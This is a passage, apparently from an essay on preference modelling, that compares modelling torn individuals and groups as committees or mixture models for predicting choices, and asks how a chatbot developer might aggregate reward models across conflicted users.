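A person can also change who is on the committee. Someone who commits to gentleness in effect dismisses the members who favoured candour, and can recall them later if they regret it. A government that settled disagreements by dismissing citizens would be a tyranny. A person's decision has authority because it is theirs to make, at least in personal matters, whereas a group needs a procedure that its members have reason to accept. Levi thinks that people and institutions should meet the same standards of rationality, but he also insists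 that there are morally relevant differences between them.

None of these moral differences affects how well a mixture model predicts choices. For prediction, a developer needs to know whether the weights stay fixed, change at random from one question to the next, or depend on earlier answers. A person's ability to revise their weights also matters for prediction, because it can make one person much less predictable than a crowd. If a conflicted user commits to gentleness, the chance that they pick A+ over B immediately falls from 62% to zero, whereas the same commitment by one member of a crowd of 100 lowers the crowd's overall rate by less than one percentage point.

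When a system has to decide what to do, what matters most is who has a claim on the outcome and who has the authority to choose. If some users want A and others want B, and all of them must get the same reply, the developer needs a fair way to choose. If one user is torn between A and B, the chatbot can offer both replies, ask which one the user would like, or send one and make it easy to request the other.

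A developer will often face many people at once, some or all of whom are torn. A committee model can help if the developer requires unanimity within each person and uses voting only between people. In the earlier example of 100 conflicted people, their individually fitted reward models would vote for A+ over B by about 98 to 2. If each person instead had an ensemble with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, all 100 ensembles would abstain on A+ against B and vote for A+ over A.
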